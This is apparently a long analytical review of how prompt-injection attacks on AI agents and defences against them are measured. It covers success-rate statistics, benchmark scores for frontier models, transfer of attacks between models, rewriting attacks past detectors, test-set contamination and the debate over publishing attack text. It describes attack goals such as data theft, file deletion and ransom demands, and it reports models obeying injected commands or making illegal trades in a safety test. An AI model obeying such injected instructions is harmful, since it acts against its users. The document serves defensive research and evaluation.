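AgentDyn's scores depend on which instructions its designers decided an agent should follow. Some of these decisions are easy to accept. In one GitHub example, the user tells the agent to follow instructions John sent by email, so the user has given John authority over that job. It is also reasonable for the agent to enter a one-time code for a purchase the user requested.

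Other examples are less clear. In one email, a friend recommends a discount website and suggests entering the user's shopping account address there. Another asks the recipient to accept a GitHub invitation through a link to a domain that isn't GitHub's own. Without more context, a careful person might treat either email as phishing, but a defence that blocked it would lose marks.

Li and colleagues emphasise the source of the text. They trust text in a site's official interface more than text in a user review, and they let attackers write only where an outsider plausibly could, such as in an advertisement. PIPETTE, by He and colleagues, emphasises purpose instead, training an agent to check that every planned tool call serves a goal the user authorised. A tool's output can supply information for that goal but cannot authorise a new one. Under this rule, the agent can enter the one-time code,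 but it can use the discount website only if the user wanted a discount.

The purpose rule is harder to apply to a broad request, such as "deal with my inbox", because almost any action might serve it. The operator then has to set limits, such as requiring the user's approval for payments. The tester also needs to record who authorised each instruction, so that others can dispute the label.

A detector given only the text cannot apply the purpose rule, because the rule depends on what the user requested. But supplying the request may not be enough. Liu gave the request to two small, older judging models, which caught between 54% and 78% of attacks on AgentDojo and τ-bench at a 1% false positive rate. The Horizon-Labs detector caught at least 82% without the request.

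In AgentDyn, agents frequently stopped to ask the user for confirmation, for example before using a one-time code, and so failed to finish. Li and colleagues therefore instructed them to complete every task without asking, even though asking would often be sensible. As a result, the scores measure how well an agent works unattended. A tester whose product has a user present could simulate that user's answers and count the agent's questions as a separate drawback.

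### What defensive training costs

Training a model to resist attacks can make it less useful. He et al. measured this on AgentDojo's 97 clean tasks after training two models on the attack collections compared earlier.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.86% | 40.21% |
| Supervised, RL-Hammer's attacks | 49.48% | 15.46% |
| Supervised, PIPETTE's attacks | 58.76% | 29.90% |
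| Reinforcement learning, PIPETTE's attacks | 59.79% | 35.05% |
| PIPETTE's full method | 64.95% | 41.24% |

Supervised training on PIPETTE's attacks protected best in the earlier comparison, but it cut the number of ordinary tasks Llama-3.1-8B completed from 39 to 29. He et al. suggest that a model trained this way may learn to stop whenever outside text sounds like a command.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the agent one reward for the whole run. An agent that ignores the attack but abandons the user's task gets zero, as does one that obeys the attacker, so the reward doesn't show which mistake to correct. PIPETTE adds feedback on each token. After the agent writes a response, the same model calculates how likely each token $y$ would have been under two extra instructions, one to ignore the attack and one to follow it:

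$$r(y) = \log \frac{P(y \mid \text{told to ignore the attack})}{P(y \mid \text{told to follow the attack})}$$

Training encourages tokens with high values and discourages those with low ones. This token feedback is possible only during training, when the developer knows which text is the attack. Removing it lowered Qwen3-4B's benign utility from 64.95% to 60.82%, a difference of four tasks.

PIPETTE's rise from 61.86% to 64.95% is a difference of only three tasks, from 60 to 63 of 97, so it doesn't show that the training made the agent more useful. It does suggest that the training caused no large loss, and results on newer models are consistent with this. Qwen3.6-27B completed 91 tasks before PIPETTE's training and 90 afterwards, compared with 82 after training with SecOPD, a rival method. The number completed by gpt-oss-20b fell from 49 to 48.

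These are all agent tasks, but retraining might also affect a model's ability to translate, summarise or answer factual questions. Jia and colleagues argue that testers should measure these abilities directly. The developers of two earlier defences, StruQ and SecAlign, had relied on a win rate, the share of prompts for which a judging model prefers the tested model's answer to a reference model's. They judged a defence harmless if the defended and undefended models had similar win rates. But both models could be poor and still beat a weak reference.

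Jia and colleagues instead recommend scoring answers against known correct ones. For $n$ questions $p_i$ with correct answers $r_i$, the absolute utility of model $f$ is

$$\text{Absolute utility} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} U\big(f(p_i), r_i\big)$$

For a multiple-choice question, $U$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a summary, $U$ can measure how closely the text matches a reference. The researchers suggest using broad test sets, such as MMLU, which has exam questions in many subjects, and OpenPromptInjection, which covers seven language tasks. Measured this way, models trained with StruQ and SecAlign had lost a substantial part of their general ability.

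The choice of undefended model for comparison also matters. The StruQ and SecAlign evaluations compared the defended model with a copy fine-tuned on clean data, which could hide any ability that both had lost. Comparing only with the original model can make unrelated gains look like effects of the defense. On AgentDyn, MetaSecAlign 70B completed 55% of the clean tasks, while Llama 3.3 70B, the model its developers started from, completed 10%. Learning to resist injections probably doesn't explain all of that gain, and the extra training may have made the model better at using tools. To separate the two effects, a tester would need both the original model and a copy given the same extra training without the attacks.

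## Interpreting attack success rates

A developer weighing a defence against the ordinary tasks it disrupts also needs to know how much risk it removes. Attack success rates are an imperfect measure of this because they vary widely with the test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's safety and abilities, gives a 0.2% success rate for a single try in one test, while a later Anthropic card gives 91% for the same model in another.

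### Repeated tries

An attacker who can send one email can usually send another. Suppose each try succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, so the result of one does not change the odds of the next. A try fails with probability $1-p$, and all $k$ tries fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. Therefore

$$P(\text{at least one success in } k \text{ tries}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

At 2% per try, an attacker with 15 tries would succeed 26% of the time.

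CAISI tested how repeating attacks affects their success rate, using five attack goals and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The average success rate was 57% after one try and 80% after 25. About a fifth of the attacks therefore failed all 25 times, whereas fewer than one in a billion would have done so if every attack had an independent 57% chance on each try.

The explanation is that some attacks are much harder than others. An attack with even a 10% chance per try would fail 25 times in a row only 7% of the time, so some of CAISI's must have been far harder than that. With $m$ cases that each have their own probability $p_i$, the average after $k$ tries is

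$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

CAISI found an average attack success rate of 57% on one try and 80% after 25. Those averages would result if attacks succeeded on 71% of tries in four-fifths of the cases and never succeeded in the rest.

Newer models show the same gap. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and the technology site VentureBeat give figures for two older Anthropic models, and the last two rows of this table come from the Opus 5 card. The final column shows the result of applying the formula for independent tries to the one-try rate.

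| Model | One try | Number of tries | Measured rate | Rate if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The formula is nearly right for Opus 4.5 at 10 tries but badly wrong at 100. The 78.6% for Opus 4.6 equals 11 out of 14, and Anthropic's later tests of this kind have 14 scenarios, so all 200 tries probably failed in three scenarios.

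The formula can also underestimate how often repeated attacks succeed, because an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the tenth try than on the first. A tester who cares about repeated attacks should therefore run them rather than extrapolate from the one-try success rate.

The calculation is different when an attacker sends the same email to many people. If 1,000 people's agents each have a 0.2% chance of obeying it, the attacker can expect to hijack about two. That average holds even if the results aren't independent. But agents that share a model may fail together, so the actual number could be zero on most days and much higher on others.

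### What 43 cases can show

None of Shaw's 43 attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded, but the true rate could still be well above zero. If it were 8.2%, the chance of seeing no successes would be $(1-0.082)^{43}$, or about 2.5%. The 95% Wilson interval puts its upper limit at the same place. For zero successes in $n$ independent cases, that limit is

$$\frac{z^2}{n+z^2} = \frac{3.84}{43+3.84} \approx 8.2\%$$

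where $z$ is 1.96. Bringing the limit down to 1% would take 381 cases without a single success.

Comparing two rates takes more cases than many testers expect. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference that really exists. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of cases needed in each condition is roughly

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

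where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates and $\bar p$ is their average. Telling 60% from 35% takes 62 cases per condition, the figure Shaw gives. Telling 5% from 2% takes about 590.

Shaw tested 43 attacks per condition and acknowledges, before giving any results, that this is too few. One of the 43 succeeded against the undefended GPT-5.6 Terra, which gives an interval of 0.4% to 12.1% for the attack success rate. Even a defence that blocked every attack could not have shown a clear improvement on that rate.

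Running the same cases many times only partly solves the problem. Anthropic tested Opus 5 on 14 scenarios in which the agent operates a computer through its screen, with 200 tries at each. About 15 of the 2,800 tries succeeded (0.54%), all in one scenario. Treating the tries as independent gives an interval of 0.3% to 0.9% for the success rate. The interval for the share of scenarios that are vulnerable is much wider, from about 1% to 31%, because it is based on one vulnerable scenario in 14. Repeated tries give a more precise success rate for the scenarios tested but provide very little information about other scenarios.

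### Goals of unequal severity

CAISI's average attack success rate of 57% covers five attack goals and gives the same weight to minor and serious ones. One goal was to make the agent send an innocuous email to a stranger. Another was to make it email the five largest files in the user's cloud drive to a stranger, delete the originals and the sent message, and demand a ransom from the user.

CAISI recommends looking at each attack goal separately. File theft seldom succeeded but would do great damage. The agent often obeyed an instruction to download and run a malicious script, which is arguably the more urgent problem because the script could enable many other attacks.

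These invented results show how much an average can conceal.

| Attacker's goal | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Send a harmless email to a stranger | 38% | 2% |
| Send the user's files to a stranger | 2% | 38% |
| Average | 20% | 20% |

A tester could weight the goals by the harm they cause. If stealing the files is 100 times as bad as sending the email, Agent B's score is about 16 times as bad as Agent A's. If stealing the files is only 10 times as bad, the ratio falls to about 7. Nobody can measure those weights precisely, so a tester who uses them should also publish the separate rates.

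However, measuring a separate rate for each goal takes more cases. Dividing 43 cases among five goals leaves eight or nine for each, and even if none of nine attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be 30%.

A low rate for a severe goal may also reflect how hard the goal is to complete. If the success check for CAISI's ransom attack required every step, an agent that stole the files but left out the ransom demand would count as having resisted the attack.

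### Choosing the denominator

Dziemian and colleagues reported a 3.2% success rate for the Gray Swan competition, counting every attempt. The rate is 12.8% as a share of the attempts submitted for judging. This higher figure leaves out people's failed drafts and covers only the attacks they thought worth entering.

A third option is to count only attacks that have already worked on some model. Gray Swan built its later benchmark this way, keeping attacks that transferred well between models. Such a set is useful for comparing models because it spends few runs on attacks that are unlikely to work, but its success rate does not estimate how often an ordinary attacker would succeed.

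These choices can change a model's score substantially. The attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.5% in the competition and 4.7% on one try in the Gray Swan benchmark that The Decoder describes, which used very strong attacks. The denominator probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because most competition attacks also had to stay hidden from the user.

Testers who allow many tries must also choose whether to report the share of tries that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one try succeeds. In Anthropic's first coding test of Opus 5, 0.56% of tries succeeded, but at least one try succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios (33%). The per-try rate matters more if an attacker has only one chance, and the per-scenario rate matters more if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed.

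### Current scores for frontier models

The most useful comparison comes from Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which it developed with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several model developers. The Opus 5 card uses an edition with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, while Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 uses one with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. All the models reasoned before acting.

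| Model | Edition | One try | Within 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Smaller | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Smaller | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Larger | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Larger | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Larger | 0.6% | 6.5% |

Meta's Muse Spark was the strongest rival on the smaller edition, with an attack success rate of 16.5% within 15 tries. The rates for two other versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, were 30.4% and 43.9%. On the larger edition, the strongest rival was Gemini 3.7 Flash at 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

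The Claude models ran without their special protections against prompt injection. Gray Swan tested rival models through their public services, which may have had protections of their own. This difference could favor the rivals but is unlikely to favor Claude. The "15 tries" probably mix different attacks, because Fable 5.1's results come from 7,124 runs of 1,804 attacks, or about four runs each, which is too few for every attack to have been repeated 15 times.

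Only five of those 7,124 runs succeeded. Most of the remaining risk was in operating a computer through its screen, where the attack success rate within 15 tries was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for calling tools. The overall rate of 1.0% therefore understates the risk for an agent that works mainly through a screen.

Newer models have since appeared. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test, though the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in at least some settings. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the cheaper Haiku 5.5 is less resistant than Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, again mostly when operating a screen. The scores in the table do not apply to Fable 5.1's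 successor, whose system card Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Similarly, scores for GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7 do not apply to GPT-6 and Gemini 4.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 rarely failed against direct injection but failed more often when the attack arrived through tools or outside content. A low attack success rate on direct injection is therefore a poor guide to how the same model will behave as an agent.

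### From 0.2% to 91%

The benchmark's attacks are fixed, but Anthropic also reports results for Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. The table shows Opus 5's results on 40 coding scenarios with 200 tries at each. The probes are a safeguard that checks tool results for injections before the model acts on them.

| Test of Opus 5 | Successful tries | Successful tries with probes | Scenarios breached without probes |
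|---|---|---|---|
| Older attacker, Opus 5 card | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 |
| Older attacker, September card | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 of 40 |
| Stronger attacker, September card | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

The rise in the second row does not show that Opus 5 became weaker, because the older Opus 4.8 handled 57% of the requests that received a valid answer. By September, Anthropic required outside testers to leave its blocking classifiers on, and when a request looked like a cyberattack, these classifiers passed it to Opus 4.8.

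Gray Swan trained the stronger attacker for longer, on more varied attacks, and on the same 40 scenarios used in the test. Anthropic calls this a stress test because real attackers rarely know the exact target or get 200 tries without being noticed.

The stronger attacker also reverses the ranking of Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. On the smaller Gray Swan edition, the attack success rate within 15 tries was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.9% for Sonnet 5. With the stronger attacker, 91% of tries succeeded against Opus 5 and 19% against Sonnet 5. Some of the failures counted under Opus 5 were Opus 4.8's, but Anthropic confirms that attacks also succeeded against Opus 5 itself.

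Fable 5.1's result is harder to interpret. The stronger attacker succeeded in 57% of tries. All of its successes came from requests passed to an older model, Opus 4.8, and none from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is encouraging, but the classifier determined which requests Fable 5.1 answered. It may have routed the most dangerous ones to Opus 4.8, leaving Fable 5.1 with easier attacks.

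### Figures that cannot be compared

Opus 5's 2.0% attack success rate and Fable 5.1's 1.0% come from different editions of the benchmark. The fair comparison uses the larger edition, where Opus 5's rate is 4.8% and Fable 5.1's is 1.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol's 20.0% and Gemini 3.7 Flash's 9.2% also come from different editions, so they do not show which model is safer.

Models that served as targets in the competitions are at a disadvantage because participants tailored attacks to them. For this reason, the Opus 5 card warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's score is not directly comparable, and the September card leaves such models out.

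Shaw reports a 2.3% attack success rate for GPT-5.6 Terra, while Gray Swan reports 30.4% for the same model. Shaw wrote new attacks and ran each once, whereas Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on several models and allowed 15 tries.

Some of Anthropic's earlier figures are mislabeled. Gray Swan found that runs of Claude 5 models marked "without thinking" had used reasoning because a default setting had changed. In the computer-use test, Opus 5's reported attack success rate without reasoning rose from 0.39% in the first card to 3.57% in the corrected one. The correction probably explains much of the increase, although the blocking classifiers were also on in the second test.

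A rate for a model also differs from a rate for a finished product. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in its Cowork product on 110 browser scenarios, with ten tries at each. Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 tries succeeded, all in scenarios that Anthropic rated as low in severity. None succeeded with auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. With no successes in 110 scenarios, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. The attacks came from earlier tests against Claude Opus 4.7, so the result does not cover an attacker who revises them to get past auto mode.

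## What publishing exact attack text gives attackers, and what it costs testers

Dziemian and colleagues published their testing software but withheld most of the attack text behind Gray Swan's competition results because they were worried about misuse. An attacker might copy a published attack or rewrite it to evade a detector. Even with no attacker involved, the text might cause trouble when an agent reads a page that quotes it. Publication can also be a problem for testers, because an attack may no longer measure how well a model resists attacks once developers have trained the model on it.

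### Copying an attack from one model to another

Dziemian and colleagues measured how well attacks transfer between models by rerunning the 2,679 attacks in their final test set, each of which had already succeeded against at least one of the 13 competition models. They ran each attack once on every competition model and on two others, skipping the computer-use attacks for models that cannot read images.

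| Model the attacks had beaten | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% when repeated | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

An attack that beats a resistant model is therefore much more useful to someone copying it than one that beats a weak model. The top row covers only 44 attacks, so its lower figure of 44% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, but the gap between the top and bottom rows is far larger than that. The bottom row also matters because many developers build agents on cheaper or older models, and text that is useless against Opus 4.5 could still hijack those agents.

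A rough comparison with the competition suggests that copied attacks succeed about five times as often as participants' own attempts did. Participants succeeded in 8.5% of their attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% against Opus 4.5, while attacks in the transfer experiment succeeded 45% and 2.5% of the time. Some of that advantage comes from rerunning attacks on the models they had originally worked against. Of the roughly 67 successes against Opus 4.5, about a third or more came from the 44 attacks that had originally worked against it.

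The experiment probably overstates how well a stranger could reuse the text. Participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, which would have made their attacks transfer more easily between models. They also knew the whole conversation and the exact tool call they had to cause, and Dziemian and colleagues asked model providers to switch off extra filters. Most importantly, each attack ran in its original scenario. A payload that names one mailbox's messages and tools needs changes before it works on another company's agent, and the experiment did not test whether someone copying the text could make them. The simulation attack described earlier worked in 21 scenarios with small changes, which suggests that some templates would need very few changes.

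### Rewriting published text

Attackers who copy an injection without adapting it often achieve little. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected injections from live websites that a deployed browser agent had read, then tested them on seven models in a sandbox with 1,024 tasks. If the original text failed, one model examined the run for the cause, and another rewrote the injection and tried again, for up to 64 attempts in all.

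| Model | Original text | Within 64 attempts | Within 64 attempts, goals that change the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.03% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

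Some of the increase comes from having more tries. If every try against Kimi K2 had an independent 0.59% chance, at least one of 64 tries would succeed about 32% of the time. The measured rate was 95%, so rewriting clearly helped there. For Sonnet 5, the same calculation gives 73%, well above the measured 31%, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of repeated tries.

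Chen and colleagues also don't show how much the original text contributed. Their attacker always started from a real injection and sometimes went back to it, and they report no comparison with an attacker that started from only a description of the goal. If the second attacker had done just as well, the published wording would have given the first almost no advantage.

Attackers also have reason to rewrite injections to get past a detector. Chen and colleagues placed their own detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, in front of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and it blocked 94.5% of the pages that carried the original injections. When the attacker could rewrite the pages, eight attempts were enough to succeed on 60% of the tasks, down from 79% without the detector. With 64 attempts, the attacker succeeded on 84%, down from 94%, and in 848 of the 862 successes the rewritten page had passed the detector.

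An attacker who knows which attacks a detector's developers used for testing can guess what it catches and vary those attacks until one gets through. How much a published list helps depends on the attacker's access to the detector. Several of the detectors discussed earlier are free to download, so an attacker can try thousands of variations privately without needing the list. If a detector is private and blocks repeat offenders, a list of attacks it probably recognises would spare the attacker some failed attempts that could get them blocked. Other evasions exploit a detector's design, such as the limited amount of text it examines at once, and keeping test cases secret doesn't prevent those.

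### Pages that quote attacks

Security researchers explain attacks by quoting them, and agents read what they write. In a study published in April 2026, Google searched the public web for known injection phrases, and most of the matches were research papers, educational posts and security articles. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) ran a similar search over 1.2 billion web addresses and rejected 57% of their 27,860 matches. Many of the rejected matches were tutorials, documentation or news about prompt injection.

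Pages that explain these attacks cause false alarms. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a post for the security company Forcepoint, Sewani points out that defenders explain attacks with the same phrases used to detect them. A filter that looks only for those phrases will stop an agent from reading the security advice its user asked for.

An agent might also obey the quotation, but there is little evidence on how often this happens. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing real injections. Compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text, and was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure. These injections were written for AI systems to follow, so the results do not give a rate for quotations. The effect of structure is still concerning, because converting an article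 to plain text can remove the box or code formatting that marks a passage as an example.

The damage that published attack text is likely to do also depends on the instructions it contains. A payload written for a test mailbox would usually fail elsewhere because it names files and addresses that exist only in the test, but a general command to delete files could do harm wherever an agent has a command line. An author who needs to show such an attack can replace the command with a placeholder and still explain how the rest works.

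### What people actually place on websites

If attackers were copying published test sets, some copies should appear on the public web. Google searched for well-known injection phrases in Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion pages a month. Its Gemini model classified the intent of each match, and people then checked the results. Most of the injections were pranks, helpful notes for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, or attempts to keep AI systems away. One site tried to send agents to a page that never finishes loading.

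A small number of injections tried to steal data, and some tried to delete files on the reader's machine. Google considered both kinds crude. It found no significant use of the more advanced data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers were not yet using that research at scale. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no underlying counts.

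Sewani describes ten cases from live sites, including a request for an API key, step-by-step instructions for a $5,000 payment, and a command to delete what may have been backups. Sewani infers organised tooling from similar wording on several sites, but ten examples are too few to establish that, and Sewani traces none of them to a published test set. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither company found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

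Khodayari and colleagues provide the counts that these two posts lack. They confirmed 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts and sorted them by purpose. An injection can have more than one purpose.

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system | 8,894 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Expose visitors that are AI systems | 3,096 |
| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
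| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Site operators had placed most of these on their own pages, often to annoy or expose the automated systems that collect their content. Only 13 tried to steal data, the kind of goal found in most test sets in this field.

Much of the text was copied. 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, and the most common one, which asks for random numbers, appeared on 373 hosts. Another appeared 1,023 times on 1,018 hosts, which looks like a setting that many operators copied from one place. But most of the templates begin with the same short command to ignore earlier instructions. That wording was already familiar in 2022, when Perez and Ribeiro named their paper after it, so finding it on a website doesn't show where the operator got it.

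The method is also more likely to find familiar wording. Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 phrases, which they had collected from published research and security posts and then varied. They would have missed an injection in entirely new words, and so would Google.

Chen and colleagues relied less on known phrases because a language model had already screened the pages their agent read. One of their 24 categories is named after InjecAgent, the 2024 test set, and some of the attacks in that category came from live websites. This is the closest any of the scans comes to showing that attackers copied from a published corpus, but the attacks were grouped by similar style, and the researchers did not trace the text to its source.

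One of Sewani's cases may have been copied from published text, though not from an attack corpus. A site had hidden a long string that Sewani interprets as a fake Anthropic control code. Anthropic's developer documentation has included a string that begins the same way and makes a Claude model refuse, so that developers can test how their software responds to a refusal. If the two strings are the same, someone turned a published testing aid into a way to make agents stop working.

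The scans therefore show people reusing short, well-known phrases, with no clear sign that they copy from published test sets. But Google, Sewani, and Khodayari and colleagues searched only public pages, and an attacker with a good payload might prefer to put it in an email or a shared document. Chen and colleagues collected 5,342 injections from shared documents and 651 from email, but did not trace where the text came from.

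### Test cases that models have already seen

The harm to testers is easier to demonstrate, although its size is also uncertain. *Gate AI* (2026), a comparison of detectors, describes it as almost certain that several public injection datasets are in the training data of any detector built on a modern foundation model. A detector can then score well on those datasets by recognising the wording, yet miss the same technique when it is phrased differently.

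Testers cannot easily check for this. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety testing, lists several levels of exposure. A model may have seen the exact test case, a paraphrase, a template for the solution, a description of the test, or repeated public discussion of it. Searching the training data for matching text can find exact copies but is unreliable for paraphrases, and outsiders seldom have a commercial model's training data. A test set that is clean when released can also end up in the next model's training data a few months later.

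One way to estimate the effect is to leave a whole dataset out of training and test on it. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) does this for detectors, using 17 datasets of attacks and harmless text. Six contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text, so a detector can get the right answer by recognising where a sentence came from, without learning anything about attacks. According to *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary random split inflated the detectors' AUC by up to 8.4 points. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless input.

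Neves and colleagues saw a larger drop with one version of their detector. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real, was 0.87 on a test set that partly overlapped with known attacks and 0.67 on one the developers had kept separate. This is weak evidence, because the first set has only 50 items and the second consists of jailbreak tests. In Liu's tests, described earlier, PIGuard caught nearly all the attacks in BIPIA, one of the public datasets that *Gate AI* names, and almost none of those in AgentDojo. Familiarity could explain part of that gap, but so could the difference between BIPIA's emails and tables and AgentDojo's tool outputs.

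### One published prompt and 200 rewordings

These results concern detectors, but Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* looks for a similar effect in the models themselves, using a safety test that is not an injection. The original prompt, which researchers published in November 2023, gives the model a chance to trade illegally on inside information. Aithos wrote 200 versions with the same meaning, 50 at each of four lengths: much shorter, slightly shorter, slightly longer and much longer. It gave each prompt to each model 100 times and counted how often the model made the illegal trade.

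Several models behaved worst on the published wording of a famous test, the opposite of what we would expect if they had memorised the right answer. Qwen 3 made the trade in about 31% of runs with the published prompt and almost never with the much shorter or much longer versions. LLaMA 3.3 made it in more than 85% of runs with the published prompt and almost never with the much shorter versions. Aithos gives conflicting accounts of how LLaMA 3.3 handled the much longer ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time, whatever the wording.

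Aithos suggests that Qwen 3 and LLaMA 3.3 had seen the prompt in training, and that this left them with a blind spot for its specific wording. But nobody checked their training data. A simpler explanation is that researchers tend to publish prompts that work, and these often produce bad behaviour more reliably than rewordings do, even on models that have never seen them. Aithos accepts this explanation for the older models, some of which showed a milder version of the pattern although their training had apparently ended before the prompt came out. Qwen 3 also did about as badly on unpublished versions of similar length, which is hard to attribute to memory of the exact words.

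So the experiment does not establish that publication changed the models. Its results are still a good reason for testers to use several wordings of each attack, since a single prompt would have made Qwen 3 look much more or much less vulnerable than it is, depending on the wording.

A tester could measure the effect of publication by writing a set of attacks, publishing a random half and keeping the rest private. Suppose both halves succeed 20% of the time against a model trained before publication. Against a later model from the same developer, the published half succeeds 4% of the time and the private half 14%. The later model's greater general resistance explains a fall of 6 percentage points in each half. The published half fell by another 10 points, probably because the later model was trained on the published text. Without the private half, the tester would have attributed the whole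 16-point fall to greater general resistance.

### The case for publication

In mbgsec's *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, the security researcher Bargury argues against privately reporting each successful prompt to the vendor. Private reporting makes sense for an ordinary software flaw because the vendor can fix it before attackers learn about it. Prompt injection has no such fix. A vendor can block the reported prompt, but another will turn up, often the same day.

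On this view, secrecy itself does harm. When a vendor announces a fix, its customers believe they are safe, but the agent still has the same powers and still follows instructions from strangers. Bargury regards these powers as a design choice in which vendors trade safety for usefulness and users have to live with the result. People cannot judge that trade without seeing what can go wrong, and vendors have less reason to hold back a risky feature if outsiders cannot criticise it. Bargury would reserve private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's architecture, which a vendor can correct.

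Writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) supports the premise, saying that a company can't solve indirect injection once and then stop working on it. Chen and colleagues' results also fit the premise, since their detector stopped nearly all the original attacks but only delayed an attacker who could rewrite them.

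Bargury's model for sharing attacks is malware, which defenders exchange openly and quickly. But Bargury adds that defenders usually publish a file's hash, a fingerprint that cannot be run. The comparison therefore supports sharing information about attacks more than printing them in full. Hashes also work badly for prompts, because attackers can easily reword a prompt to change its hash. One convincing demonstration, perhaps a video, is enough to give users a vivid warning without publishing thousands of payloads ready to paste.

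Developers of defences have a stronger case for getting the exact text, because a description of each technique could hardly serve as training data. Chen and colleagues trained BrowseSafe-Guard on 29,500 pairs of pages that were identical except for the injection. On HTML pages, it wrongly flagged 1.35% of harmless pages, compared with 14.32% for GPT-6 Astra, and its F1 score was also higher. The test pages came from the same collection as the training pages, which favours BrowseSafe-Guard.

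Open access matters most to small developers. Neves and colleagues, who mostly work for a small Brazilian company, had to drop some datasets after checking the licences. Their detector's F1 score fell by about 0.16 on an interim measure, and longer training on the remaining data recovered only 0.02. A small company probably couldn't run a competition to replace the missing attacks, as a large laboratory could.

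The other main argument is that attackers will find these attacks anyway. Techniques seem easy to rediscover. Chen and colleagues' automated attacker worked on each of seven models separately, yet it succeeded on the same 284 of the 1,024 tasks every time. Exact wording may be harder to rediscover. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models. Nine people contributed to one group, but each of the other four, including the simulation attack, came from just one of the 464 participants. Publishing the simulation attack's template would give other attackers wording that few of them seem likely to write themselves, at least in three weeks.

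### The same premise, the opposite conclusion

Cox, another security writer, agrees with Bargury that nobody can patch prompt injection and concludes that testers should keep their prompts secret. Miessler (2025) quotes Cox's argument at length in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC* to answer it. Cox reasons that publishing a successful prompt cannot lead to a patch if no patch is possible. Developers who defend against 50,000 prompts still face a nearly endless supply of variations, while an attacker needs only one prompt and the patience to keep changing it. Cox therefore compares these prompts to zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that the software's developer has not yet fixed.

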